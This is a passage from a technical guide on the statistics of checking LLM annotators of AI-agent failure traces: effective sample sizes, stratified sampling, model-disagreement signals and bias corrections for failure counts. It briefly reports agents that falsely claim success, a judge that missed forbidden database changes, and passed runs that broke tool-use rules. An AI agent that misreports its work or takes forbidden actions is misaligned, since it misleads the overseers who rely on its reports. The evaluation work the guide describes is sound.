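### Fourteen labels from one trace are worth fewer than 14

So far, we have treated the 140 labels from ten MAST traces as independent. But errors probably cluster in difficult traces, and mistaking one failure mode for a neighbouring one makes two labels wrong.

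The size of this effect follows from the variance of an average. Suppose each trace has m labels, each label's correctness has variance v, and the correctness of any two labels on the same trace has correlation r. The variance of their sum contains m terms of v and m(m − 1) terms of r × v. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average:

variance = (v / m) × (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If the labels were independent, the variance would be v / m. The factor in the second bracket, called the design effect, is how many times larger the sample must be to make up for the correlation. Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent labels.

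With 14 labels per trace and a within-trace correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 13 × 0.1 = 2.3. The 140 MAST labels then provide about as much information as 61 independent labels, and the interval for kappa widens to roughly 0.54 to 1.00. With a correlation of 0.3, they are equivalent to 29 independent labels. If each trace's labels were either all right or all wrong, they would be equivalent to ten. The true correlation for o1 is unknown, and ten traces would be too few to estimate it well.

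Having few traces also makes it harder to estimate how much traces vary. Anglin corrects for this by multiplying the effective sample size by (z / t)², where t comes from Student's t-distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of groups (here, traces) minus one. For ten traces, t is 2.26 and the factor is 0.75, so the effective sample size falls from 61 labels to about 46.

The correction also widens the interval around the 94% accuracy. If the 140 labels were independent, the Wilson interval would be 89% to 97%. With an effective sample of 46, it is 83% to 98%. At those accuracies, about 450 to 3,900 of the 22,988 labels in the full MAST data set would be wrong.

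Anglin's simulations used texts grouped by writer, but the structure is the same. They had 5 to 50 writers with about 30 texts each, a true score of 0.90 and a correlation of about 0.11. Intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only about 65% of the time when they ignored the grouping. With both corrections, they contained it close to 95% of the time.

Spreading a sample over many groups therefore helps. With 400 texts and a correlation of 0.1, Anglin found a margin of 4.3 percentage points when each person had written ten of the texts, and 9.3 points when each had written 50. When texts were instead drawn at random from everyone's writing, ordinary intervals were accurate without correction.

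Agent traces can form groups in the same way, since runs of one task often fail for the same reason. Im's 2,160 runs came from 90 tasks with 24 runs each. If the judge's errors on runs of the same task had a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 3.3, and the runs would provide about as much information as 650 independent ones. A team that has time to read 90 of these runs would learn more from one run of every task than from ten runs of each of nine tasks.

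It's still worth marking all 14 failure modes on each trace, because reading the trace takes most of the time and marking the other 13 modes adds little. But the team shouldn't count 14 marks on one trace as 14 traces when it calculates its margin of error.

The penalty is also smaller for recall, because recall is calculated only from real failures and a MAST trace has about two of them. If failures in the same trace have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is about 1.12, so the 33 traces needed for pooled recall become 36. Kappa uses all 14 labels in each trace, and a margin of 0.10 requires 318 labels. That would take 23 traces if the labels were independent, but 53 with a correlation of 0.1.

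The interval around F1 has no simple formula, so Anglin uses a bootstrap, which simulates repeated sampling. For agent traces, a program would draw traces from the sample at random, allowing repeats, then draw labels within each trace and calculate F1. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results would form the interval. Anglin first adds one artificial group with a true flag, a false flag, a miss and a correct non-flag, because the basic bootstrap, like the Wald method, gives intervals that are too narrow in small samples.

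### Finding at least one error

Sometimes the team only needs to know whether a certain error happens at all, or to rule out that it is common. If the error occurs in a share p of traces, the chance that a random sample of n traces contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an LLM mislabels 5% of traces, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one error. People who check 59 traces and find no errors can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 5%. The same confidence that the rate is below 1% requires 299 checks with no errors. Dividing three by the number of error-free checks gives an approximate upper limit on the error rate.

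The team should decide before checking what to do if it finds an error. One error in 59 checks is compatible with an error rate of up to 7.8%, so the team couldn't claim a rate below 5%. A plan that allows for one error needs 93 checks to support a claim that the rate is below 5%, and 473 to support a claim that it is below 1%. If the team discarded samples with errors and drew new ones until one had no errors, the result would be meaningless.

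Reviewers also overlook errors. If they notice only four in five, a true error rate of 5% will look like 4%, and the team will need 74 clean checks instead of 59.

The same formula shows how many traces a team may have to read to find a blind spot. Im's small judge passed all 11 runs in which the agent made a forbidden database change, so checking any one of them would have exposed the problem. But if forbidden changes occurred in only 2% of traces, a team would have to read 149 random traces for a 95% chance of seeing one. For a failure mode that occurs in 1.5% of traces, the number rises to 199. If the annotator misses 23% of those failures, the team would have to read 867 random traces for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss.

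### Showing that the annotator can replace a person

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a formal test of whether an LLM can replace a human annotator. The test requires at least three people to label the same items, and it measures whether the LLM represents the group about as well as one of its members does.

With three people, Ana, Ben and Cleo, the test works as follows:

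1. Leave out Ana. For each trace, count how many of the other two agree with the LLM and how many agree with Ana.
2. Calculate the share of traces on which the LLM does at least as well as Ana, and the share on which Ana does at least as well as the LLM. Ties count towards both shares.
3. Test whether the LLM's share is significantly greater than Ana's share minus an allowance, called epsilon. If it is, the LLM wins against Ana.
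4. Do the same for Ben and Cleo, with stricter significance thresholds because there are several tests.
5. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of the people, which here means two of the three.

The allowance accounts for an LLM being cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.

The choice of allowance can decide the result. In a hypothetical set of 100 traces, Ana and the LLM tie on 80, Ana is closer to the other two people on 12, and the LLM is closer on eight. Counting ties for both, Ana's share is 92% and the LLM's is 88%. The LLM wins with an allowance of 0.2 (p = 0.0003) but not with an allowance of 0.1 (p = 0.09), though it might with more traces. An LLM can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces.

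Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten data sets, including restaurant reviews, article summaries and images of skin lesions, but no agent traces. They recommend at least 30 items, because the statistical test is unreliable with fewer. With an allowance of 0.2, the best LLM for each data set usually passed with fewer than 100 labelled items, and in half the cases with fewer than 50. With an allowance of 0.1, it typically needed 100 to 150, and on three data sets it never passed. At half an hour per trace, three people would need 75 to 150 hours in total to each label 50 to 100 traces.

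Rare failure modes are a serious difficulty here because a program can pass without ever finding one. If a mode occurs in 1.5% of traces, a program that never flags it will tie with careful people on nearly all the other traces. It will trail them by at most about 1.5 percentage points, which is well within any of the suggested allowances. Something similar happened in one of the ten data sets, where people gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency. The only LLM that passed on consistency without worked examples was a small Mistral model, which also gave the top score most of the time.

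Calderon and colleagues' remedy is to weight each item in inverse proportion to how common its majority label is, so that failures and non-failures count equally overall. This makes the test fairer but greatly reduces the effective sample size. If ten of 100 traces contain the failure, the effective sample size by their formula is 36. If three of 200 do, it is 12.

A single test over all 14 modes could also hide differences between them. On the skin images, every LLM passed the test for features involving colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. An LLM annotating agent failures might likewise pass the test for step repetition but fail it for loss of conversation history.

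Even a convincing pass doesn't show whether the LLM's remaining errors all fall in one kind of trace, because the test only compares how often the LLM and a person agree with the rest of the group. Calderon and colleagues also found in simulations that an LLM passed more easily when the human annotators were unreliable, so they recommend reporting human agreement with the result and using a smaller allowance when that agreement is low.

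### Why "check 5%" is a poor rule

The table below gives numbers for several purposes, using the MAST examples where possible. All intervals are at the 95% level.

| Purpose | Assumptions | Traces to check |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the error rate for one label within 2 points | 6% of labels are wrong | 542, or 408 for a fixed set of 1,642 |
| Estimate pooled recall within 10 points | Recall about 0.75; 2.2 real failures per trace; correlation 0.1 | 36 |
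| Estimate recall for one common mode within 10 points | Recall about 0.75; 30% of traces have the failure | 234 |
| Estimate recall for one rare mode within 10 points | Recall about 0.75; 1.5% of traces have the failure | 4,667 |
| Estimate pooled kappa within 0.10 | Kappa 0.77; 15% of labels are failures; 14 labels per trace; correlation 0.1 | 53 |
| Support an error rate below 5% | No errors found; one label per trace | 59 |
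| Support an error rate below 1% | No errors found; one label per trace | 299 |
| See a rare mode at least once | 1.5% of traces have the failure | 199 |
| Justify replacing a person | Three people label every trace; allowance 0.2 | Usually 50 to 100 |

Correcting the failure counts takes a separate calculation, and so does repeating the check over time.

None of these numbers is a fixed share of the data. The precision of an estimate depends almost entirely on how many traces people check, and hardly at all on how many they leave unchecked, unless they check a large part of the set. A 5% rule therefore demands too little from small data sets and too much from large ones:

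| Traces in the data set | 5% sample | Reading time | Highest error rate compatible with a clean check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 5 hours | 26% |
| 1,642 | 82 | 41 hours | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 hours | 0.06% |

Morin and Marttinen Larsson (2025), in *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation*, calculated how many classifications to check instead of choosing a percentage. They had GPT-5 classify 99,406 uses of the verb "consider" in historical texts, then sort the 44,527 relevant ones by grammatical form. For a margin of one percentage point and an expected accuracy of 96%, they needed to check 1,454 classifications from the first task (1.5%) and 1,428 from the second (3.2%). The two samples are almost the same size, although the first data set is more than twice as large. With the same margin and expected accuracy, checking one label in the 1,642 MAST traces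 would require 778 of them, or 47%.

Their results also show that a sample can be large enough overall but too small to measure accuracy within subgroups. GPT-5 was right on about 99% of the checked lines in both tasks. But Morin and Marttinen Larsson had spread each sample over roughly 85 combinations of decade and genre, so a typical combination contributed only about 17 lines. The lowest accuracy in any combination was 91.3% in the first task and 87.5% in the second. The latter could mean a single error in eight lines, for which the Wilson interval runs from 53% to 98%. Only checking more lines from that combination could show whether GPT-5 had real trouble with it.

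## Which traces should people check?

People can read about 100 traces in 50 hours. If the team draws them as a simple random sample, every trace has the same chance of selection, so the annotator's error rate in the sample is a fair estimate of its error rate in the whole set. But most of the labels people read will be correct. In a targeted sample, the team picks traces where it suspects a mistake, so people find more errors, but the sample's error rate is far too high to describe the whole set.

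In a stratified sample, the team divides the traces into groups, called strata, and draws a set number at random from each. It can draw more heavily from a suspicious group and still estimate the overall rate, because it knows how large each group is.

### An example with 1,000 traces

Suppose an LLM annotator has labelled 1,000 traces for one failure mode, and a second LLM has labelled them too. The models disagree on 100 traces and agree on 900. People check 50 traces from each group and find that the annotator was wrong on 20 of the disputed traces and two of the others. (On a yes-or-no label, one of the models must be wrong on every disputed trace, so the second model was wrong on the other 30. Simply adopting its labels would make things worse.)

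The annotator was wrong on 22 of the 100 checked traces, but 22% is not its error rate, since disputed traces make up half of the sample and only a tenth of the data. Inverse-probability weights correct for this. Each checked trace counts as one divided by its chance of selection:

| Group | Traces | Checked | Chance of selection | Weight | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
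| Models disagree | 100 | 50 | 1 in 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Models agree | 900 | 50 | 1 in 18 | 18 | 2 | 36 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | | | 22 | 76 |

The weighted error rate is 7.6%, about a third of the raw rate. Im's estimates for all 2,160 customer-service runs came from 120 labelled runs weighted the same way.

Nearly half of the estimated errors, 36 of 76, are in traces on which the models agreed. A team that read only the 100 disputed traces would correct about 40 labels and miss the other 36 errors.

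The estimate of 36 errors in the agreed group is rough because it comes from two errors in 50 checks. The Wilson interval for the group's error rate runs from 1.1% to 13.5%, or 10 to 121 errors. One more error found in that group would have raised the overall estimated error rate by 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for one more in the disputed group.

### How to divide the checks

If the goal is to estimate the overall error rate as precisely as possible, Neyman allocation gives the best division of the checks. It is named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, and it makes each group's share proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its labels' correctness:

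checks in group h = total checks × N_h × s_h / (sum of N × s over all groups)

N_h is the number of traces in the group, and s is the standard deviation, which is √(p × (1 − p)) for an error rate p. In the example, N_h × s is 100 × √(0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 49 for the disputed group and 900 × √(0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 176 for the agreed group. The disputed group should therefore get 49 / (49 + 176) of the checks, or about 22 out of 100.

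The disputed group doesn't get more checks, even though its error rate is ten times as high, because the agreed group is nine times as large, so uncertainty about the agreed group's error rate matters much more to the total. A team that only wants to find errors should use nearly all of its checks on disputed traces, where each check finds an average of 0.4 errors, compared with 0.04 in the agreed group.

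The table compares several ways to allocate 100 checks if the true error rates are 40% and 4%. The margins are for 95% intervals and leave out the finite-population correction.

| Design | Disputed traces | Other traces | Errors people would find | Margin for the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 10 | about 90 | 8 | ±5.2 points |
| Neyman | 22 | 78 | 12 | ±4.4 points |
| Equal | 50 | 50 | 22 | ±5.1 points |
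| Heavily targeted | 90 | 10 | 36 | ±11 points |
| Disputed only | 100 | 0 | 40 | no estimate |

A simple random sample would need 138 traces to match the precision of Neyman allocation, which therefore saves about 19 hours of reading. Much of that saving comes from sampling disputed and other traces separately. If the team did this but kept disputed traces at 10% of the sample, it would need 115 traces, and Neyman allocation would save only 13% of those. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) similarly reports that, in its two-stage design, letting the review rate differ between two groups saved at most 12.9% of human reviews, and only when the LLM predicted human ratings well in one group and badly in the other.

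Neyman allocation also requires error rates that the team doesn't know yet. A small pilot can estimate them, but if it finds no errors in a group, the formula assigns that group no checks. With a true error rate of 4%, 20 pilot checks would find no errors 44% of the time. Adding two imaginary errors and two imaginary correct labels to each group's pilot counts, as in the Agresti–Coull interval, keeps the estimated error rate above zero.

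Targeted checks can improve the annotator with little expert time. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had six LLMs label 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions using an early set of definitions. Two experts then spent about three hours each labelling some of the remarks on which the models disagreed most and explaining their reasons. An LLM used their answers to rewrite the definitions. With the new definitions, LLM labels matched expert ones 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for definitions that the same experts had developed by hand over six months. The experts had already done those six months of work, so a team new to its data would probably need more than three hours to get similar results.

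### Disagreement between models

The worked example assumes that people find many more errors where two models disagree. The closest real test of this on agents is small. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in small teams with a scripted teammate who causes trouble, for instance by pressing for an unsafe shortcut. Two Claude models labelled each message from an agent to this teammate as complying, challenging, hedging and so on, and GPT-5 settled their disagreements. The final label determined the teammate's next line.

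Two people then labelled 20 messages each without seeing the models' labels. They differed from the final label on seven of the 40. These were three of the five messages (60%) on which the two Claude judges had disagreed with each other, and four of the other 35 (11%). Five messages drawn at random would include three or more of the seven only about 3% of the time, which suggests that disagreement between the judges helps predict where people will differ from the final label. Still, most of the differences were in messages on which the judges had agreed.

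When more models vote, reviewing every item they disagree on catches more of the errors but also means reading more items that are correct. In Kohli's main data set, the majority vote of nine models was wrong on 280 of 1,000 items. The models were unanimous on 319 items, and the vote was wrong on about 29 of those. A reviewer who read the other 681 items would therefore find 90% of the errors, but the vote would be wrong on only 37% of the items read, compared with 28% of a random sample. With nine models, it makes more sense to start with the most evenly split votes.

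*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* ranks items by vote entropy, which also works when the models choose among many labels:

disagreement = −(sum of p × log₂ p over all labels) / log₂ n

Here n is the number of models and p is the share of them that chose a given label. If six models each pick one primary failure mode, the score is 0 when they all agree, 0.39 when they split evenly between two modes, and 1 when they all choose differently. For a yes-or-no label, counting the votes on the smaller side ranks the traces in the same order.

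In the tutoring study, three LLMs also labelled 825 remarks that the experts had already labelled, and they were less accurate where they disagreed more. Averaging the disagreement scores for each label showed which definitions were hard to apply. When the LLMs used the experts' final definitions, their F1 was 0.43 on the ten labels with the most disagreement and 0.67 on the ten with the least. The researchers had first asked models to imitate individual experts, but this produced little variety. Models from different providers differed much more than models from the same provider.

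*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) argues that a second model can flag errors the annotator is certain about, which the annotator's own signals can't reveal. The paper measures how surprising the first model's answer is to a second model, and treats a very surprising answer as a likely error. This method misses mistakes that both models make.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that LLMs disagree with each other, and with people, mostly on texts that people also disagree on. A sample of traces that models label differently will therefore contain many unclear cases, which makes it useful for finding weak definitions.

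### Repeated runs

Running the annotator several times on the same trace costs little, and a label that changes between runs is probably unreliable. But many annotators rarely change their labels. Mazumder and Lia's annotator gave identical labels in all three runs, so repetition would have identified no traces to check.

Im's judge changed its verdict on 1.8% of runs, or about 39 of 2,160. According to the weighted human labels, it was wrong about how the agent had handled the request in roughly 900 runs. Reviewers who checked only the runs with changed verdicts would have found at most about 4% of these errors.

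In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) studied repetition on a larger scale by having models answer each exam question 50 times. Ding compared how often the models repeated their most common answer with whether it was correct. The rank correlations were positive for every model and test, but only 0.20 to 0.59.

The results were worst for GPT-4.1, the largest of the three OpenAI models tested, on graduate-level science questions. In 77% of cases, it gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and those answers were wrong 48% of the time. Choosing the less consistent cases would have helped a reviewer only a little, because the overall error rate was 52% and about 71% of the errors were in the consistent cases.

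These are 2025 models, and Ding's small follow-up with newer Claude models had mixed results. Claude Sonnet 4.6's consistent answers were wrong 20% of the time, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, so a more capable model's consistency isn't necessarily more informative.

### Stated confidence

An LLM annotator can also rate its own confidence, and these ratings sometimes predict how often it agrees with people. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), an LLM judge decided which of two stories was more similar to a third and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It agreed with people 92.8% of the time when its rating was 5, but no more often than chance when its rating was 2 or 3.

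Other models' confidence ratings are much less useful. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, gave 20 models 524 items from a set of cognitive tests and asked whether they would keep or withdraw each answer and whether they would bet on it. Fourteen passed a screen for meaningful confidence. In these models, a random correct answer had a higher confidence score than a random wrong one 62% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

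Gemini 3.1 Pro kept almost all its answers, and those were no more accurate than the few it withdrew. DeepSeek-R1 was less accurate when it was more confident. Only 25.3% of the answers it kept were correct, compared with 98.6% of those it withdrew. A team that checked the traces with withdrawn answers would have read mostly correct labels.

Teams should therefore test a model's confidence on labels that people have already checked before using it to choose traces. The random part of an earlier validation sample is enough to reveal a signal as bad as DeepSeek-R1's. Cacioli also found that a model's confidence could be informative on one type of item and useless on another, so the test should use agent traces.

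### Conflict with a rule-based check

Rules use different evidence from an LLM, so they are more likely to make different mistakes. Im's simple rule about database changes disagreed with the main LLM judge on 21.8% of runs. By Im's published agreement rates, the rule matched the human labels for request handling 18.2 percentage points more often than the judge did. Because the verdict is pass or fail, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. The rule must therefore have been right and the judge wrong in about 20.0% of all runs, and the reverse in about 1.8%.

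People would have sided against the judge in roughly nine out of ten of its conflicts with the rule. These conflicts also included all 11 forbidden database changes that people had found. For this judge, no other signal discussed here works nearly as well. However, about half of the judge's errors were in runs where the rule made the same mistake.

A developer without an answer key can still write some rules of this kind. For example, the trace should contain a test run if the agent claims to have run the tests, and a successful call to the refund tool if it claims to have issued a refund.

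With enough labelled examples, a team can train a small classifier instead. Advani trained simple word-count models to recognise false successes and tested them on tasks that weren't in the training data. The classifiers scored 0.83 at telling false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with at most 0.65 for the LLM judges. When flagging the same number of runs, they found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge. Advani recommends using them to decide what people should look at first. The classifiers need labels from the same kind of agent, which the benchmark supplied in this case without extra work.

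### Known clusters

If earlier checks have shown that the annotator does poorly on one framework, on long traces or on a particular failure mode, these can become strata in the next sample. If there are no earlier checks, disagreement between models can give a rough idea of where the annotator does poorly, because it is easy to measure on every trace. Wu and colleagues had two judges label 51,279 messages. The judges agreed on 96% of messages in tests of taking initiative but on only 67% in tests where an agent took over another model's work. Four of the eight types of test contained 47% of the messages and 72% of the disagreements. In those four, a message often came close to a label without quite fitting it, such as when an agent hinted at something instead of asking.

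Known clusters of disagreement show where the annotator made mistakes before, but they don't help people find new kinds of mistakes or mistakes in traces that nobody has read.

The next table puts four of the signals side by side. The figures for Im and Ding are reconstructed from published rates.

| Signal | Material | Share flagged | Wrong when flagged | Wrong when not flagged | Share of errors not flagged |
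|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges disagree (Wu and colleagues) | 40 agent messages | 13% | 60% | 11% | 57% |
| Judge and simple rule disagree (Im) | 2,160 agent runs | 22% | 92% | 28% | 52% |
| Nine models not unanimous (Kohli) | 1,000 sentence pairs | 68% | 37% | 9% | 10% |
| Same answer in fewer than 80% of runs (Ding, GPT-4.1) | science questions | 23% | 65% | 48% | 71% |

The rows cover material too different to support a general ranking of the signals. But no signal catches nearly all the errors unless it flags most of the data.

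### Why traces without a flag need checking

"Flagged" can also mean that the annotator reported a failure. Checking only those reports would leave out every miss, because misses are in the labels that report no failure. Those labels may seem to offer nothing to check, since they don't name a fault that a reviewer can look up. In the 1,000-decision example, the 144 flags contain 24 errors and the 856 non-flags contain 36.

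*Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) used an LLM judge to decide whether facts in meeting summaries were supported by the transcript. Two people checked a sample split evenly between facts the judge had accepted and facts it had rejected. Among the facts where both people disagreed with the judge, it had wrongly accepted 84 and wrongly rejected nine. Checking only the rejected facts would have missed all 84 wrong acceptances and made the judge look excellent.

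Runs that pass the benchmark need checking too. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested customer-service runs against five rules about tool use. They found violations in 21 of the 265 runs that the benchmark had passed (8%) and confirmed the violations in the original traces.

A common solution is to sample the same number of traces for each label the annotator assigned. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) did this with claims about users, which a judge had sorted into four classes, two of which meant the claim was acceptable. A person checked 100 claims from each class, out of about 143,600 in total, in shuffled order and without seeing the judge's labels.

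*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) took 15 answers from each of nine models, so that it tested its judge equally often on weak and strong models, and spread each set of 15 across the judge's possible scores. For agent traces, the equivalent would be to check an equal number from each framework. This works well for comparing frameworks, but it is inefficient for estimating an overall rate if most traces come from one framework.

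Both *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* and the scientific-laws paper warn that their agreement figures from such samples describe the validation sample, not the full data. The difference is largest for recall. If people check 100 flags and 100 non-flags drawn from the 1,000-decision example, they should find about 83 real failures among the flags and four among the non-flags. Without weighting, the annotator seems to have caught 83 of 87 failures, a recall of 95%. But each checked flag represents 1.44 decisions and each checked non-flag represents 8.56, so the weighted counts are 120 caught and 36 missed, and recall is 77%.

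Recall, accuracy and kappa all need this correction, but precision doesn't because it uses only the flags. Because each miss has such a large weight, the weighted recall is uncertain. It would be 88% if people had happened to find two misses instead of four, and 67% if they had found seven.

A MAST trace selected for a step-repetition flag also provides labels for the 13 other failure modes. All 14 labels get the same weight because the weight depends on the trace's chance of selection.

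### What a team loses by leaving out ambiguous traces

Ambiguous traces take the longest to read, and reviewers often can't reach a clear answer on them, so researchers sometimes remove them before the check. In the worked example, leaving out the 100 disputed traces would reduce the measured error rate from 7.6% to 4%, though the annotator would be no more accurate. The 4% would be correct for the undisputed traces, but readers will probably apply it to all traces.

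Excluding ambiguous traces can remove a large share of failures. Advani's 91.5% agreement between people and text patterns doesn't cover the 21% of failed runs that the patterns classed as ambiguous. The exclusions may also be uneven, since the patterns classed 17% of failed airline runs as ambiguous and 24% of failed retail runs. If one framework's traces are ambiguous more often than another's, removing them from both will make the frameworks look more alike or reverse their order.

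*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* points out that keeping only labels with a confidence of 5 would make its judge more reliable but would probably bias the data towards easier cases. A team that can't adjudicate every ambiguous trace can instead check a random sample of them as a separate stratum and report how many remain undecided. This keeps in the review some of the traces most likely to reveal a poorly defined boundary between two failure modes.

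### A mixed design with a random share

Most teams want both to estimate the error rate and to find errors, so it makes sense to choose some traces at random from the full set and the rest from the disputed ones. In the worked example, if 50 of the 100 checks went to randomly chosen traces, about five of those traces would be disputed. The other 50 checks would all go to disputed traces. People would find about 24 errors, three times as many as in a simple random sample of 100. The margin for the weighted error rate would be 5.3 points, nearly the same as the simple random sample's 5.2.

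The reserved share also protects the team from inaccurate uncertainty scores. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) takes targeting further by giving every item its own chance of selection, which is higher where the model is less certain. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, warn that inaccurate scores can make the estimate worse than one from a simple random sample. An item that the model was wrongly sure about has a tiny chance of selection, so it gets a very large weight if it is selected. An error found in a trace with a 1% chance counts as 100 errors. They blend the targeted chances with uniform ones, relying less on the scores when the scores are poor, so that the estimate is never worse than uniform sampling would give. A fixed random share is a cruder version of the same idea. If it covers 5% of the traces, every trace has at least a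 5% chance of selection, so no trace can have a weight above 20.

For 1,000 agent traces and 100 checks, the procedure could look like this:

1. Draw 50 traces at random from the whole set, including those without any reported failure, before looking at any of the signals.
2. Put the remaining traces into groups by signal. Conflicts with a rule-based check come first if there are any, then disagreements between models, then known clusters and flags for rare failure modes.
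3. Draw the other 50 at random within those groups, and record how many traces each group contained.
4. Shuffle all 100 together and don't tell reviewers why any trace was chosen.
5. Calculate each trace's weight from its total chance of selection.

A trace in a suspicious group can enter the sample through either draw. If it has a 5% chance in the random draw and, failing that, a 40% chance in the targeted one, its total chance is 1 − 0.95 × 0.60 = 43%, and its weight is 2.3. A trace with no signal can only enter through the random draw, so its weight is 20. Traces that someone picks by hand because they look interesting can help explain an error, but they must be left out of the rates because their chance of selection is unknown.

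Half is a reasonable starting point for the random share. Fifty random traces have a 92% chance of including at least one error of a type that affects 5% of traces, but only a 64% chance if it affects 2%. A team that is using an annotator for the first time, or has not yet tested its signals, should use a larger share. The random share can shrink once several rounds have shown that a signal works, but it shouldn't reach zero, because only the random draw can reveal errors that none of the signals flag.

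## How can the checked labels correct the failure counts?

The human labels from a spot check can also correct the LLM annotator's failure counts. A team that reads perhaps 100 of the 1,642 MAST traces can then estimate how often a failure mode occurs in all of them.

### Why the raw count is biased

An annotator's count for a failure mode includes the real failures it caught and the traces it flagged falsely:

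flagged share = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false-flag rate

The false-flag rate is one minus the specificity. In the 1,000-decision example, recall is 0.769 and the false-flag rate is 0.0284, so the raw count is too high for modes that occur in fewer than about 11% of traces and too low for more common modes.

The accuracy of a count therefore depends on the balance between misses and false flags, which F1 hardly reflects. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) used 201 human judgments to compare ways of deciding whether a recommended film, toy or business exists in a catalogue. Answering "yes" every time had an F1 of 0.78, as good as some real matching rules, but overstated the share of existing items by 36 percentage points. The LLM judge that Ravikumar chose made 24 errors. It missed 16 existing items and wrongly accepted eight that were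 not in the catalogue, so its estimate of the share was four points too low.

### Working backwards from the error rates

Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

The numerator removes false flags, and the division corrects for misses. If the annotator flags a mode in 15% of traces, the Rogan–Gladen estimate with the example's error rates is (0.15 − 0.0284) / 0.741, or 16.4%. For the MAST set, that is about 269 traces instead of 246.

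Sometimes the correction changes very little. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to look for security vulnerabilities in skills, the packages of instructions and code that agents load for particular jobs. Correcting for the classifier's recall of 82.5% and specificity of 94.2% raised the estimated share of vulnerable skills from 26.1% to 26.5%. The change was small because misses and false flags nearly cancelled out, as they would do exactly if about 25% of skills were vulnerable.

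For rare modes, the correction can give an impossible negative rate. If the annotator flags a mode in 2% of the 1,642 traces, or about 33, the formula gives (0.02 − 0.0284) / 0.741, or −1.1%. A false-flag rate of 2.8% should produce about 47 flags even if the mode never occurs, and the chance of getting 33 or fewer is about 2%. The pooled false-flag rate is therefore probably too high for this mode.

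*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such negative estimates to zero. But a zero suggests that the failure never happens, when the likelier explanation is that an error rate is wrong. Ravikumar got negative estimates in three of four cases for the film catalogue, where the specificity was estimated from three human labels. He kept the uncorrected rates as the main result.

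The obvious remedy is to measure the false-flag rate for the rare mode itself, but this requires reading many traces. Assuming the same recall, a mode flagged in 2% of traces has a corrected rate of 2.0% if the false-flag rate is 0.5%, and 0.7% if it is 1.5%. Estimating a false-flag rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 checked traces that don't contain the failure. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) also bases the size of its validation samples on the number of negatives required.

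People can instead read all 33 flagged traces in about 17 hours. If 20 of the flags are correct and recall is 0.77, the estimate is 20 / 0.77, or 26 traces (1.6%). This method still uses the pooled recall, but it removes the uncertainty about false flags.

No formula can recover failures from an annotator that flags nothing. The quality gate that Zhang and colleagues studied raised no flags, so the Rogan–Gladen estimate was zero or less despite the 23 confirmed defects. They also calculated that if a gate with a recall of about 0.2 flagged 10% of conversations, the true defect rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on the exact recall and on the specificity, which nobody had measured.

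### How uncertain the Rogan–Gladen estimate is

The corrected rate needs a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in recall and specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this variance, before a small-sample adjustment:

variance = [f(1 − f)/N + (1 − t)² × s(1 − s)/m₀ + t² × r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r + s − 1)²

Here f is the flagged share among N unread traces, t is the corrected rate, r is recall and s is specificity. Among the checked traces, m₁ have the failure and m₀ do not. The three terms in the square brackets come from the flagged share, the specificity and the recall.

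At the example's rates, with 100 checked traces and 1,542 unread ones, the recall term makes up 47% of the variance, although only about 16 of the checked traces contain the failure. If the annotator labeled more traces, only the first term would shrink, and it makes up 14% of the variance.

The denominator, recall + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect annotator and 0 for one that flags failures and non-failures at the same rate. Dividing by J makes an error in the numerator 1.35 times as large when J is 0.74 and five times as large when J is 0.2.

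### Measuring the gap directly

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't use recall or specificity. It starts with the annotator's average on the unread traces and adds a correction measured on the checked ones:

estimate = annotator's rate on unread traces + (people's rate − annotator's rate on checked traces)

Suppose the annotator flags a failure in 15% of the 1,542 unread traces. In 100 randomly chosen traces, the annotator flags 14 and people find the failure in 16. Both identify it in the same 12 traces, so the annotator has two false flags and four misses. The corrected failure rate is 15% + (16% − 14%) = 17%.

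PPI++ adds a weight, λ, that controls how much the annotator's labels count:

estimate = people's rate on checked traces + λ × (annotator's rate on unread traces − its rate on checked traces)

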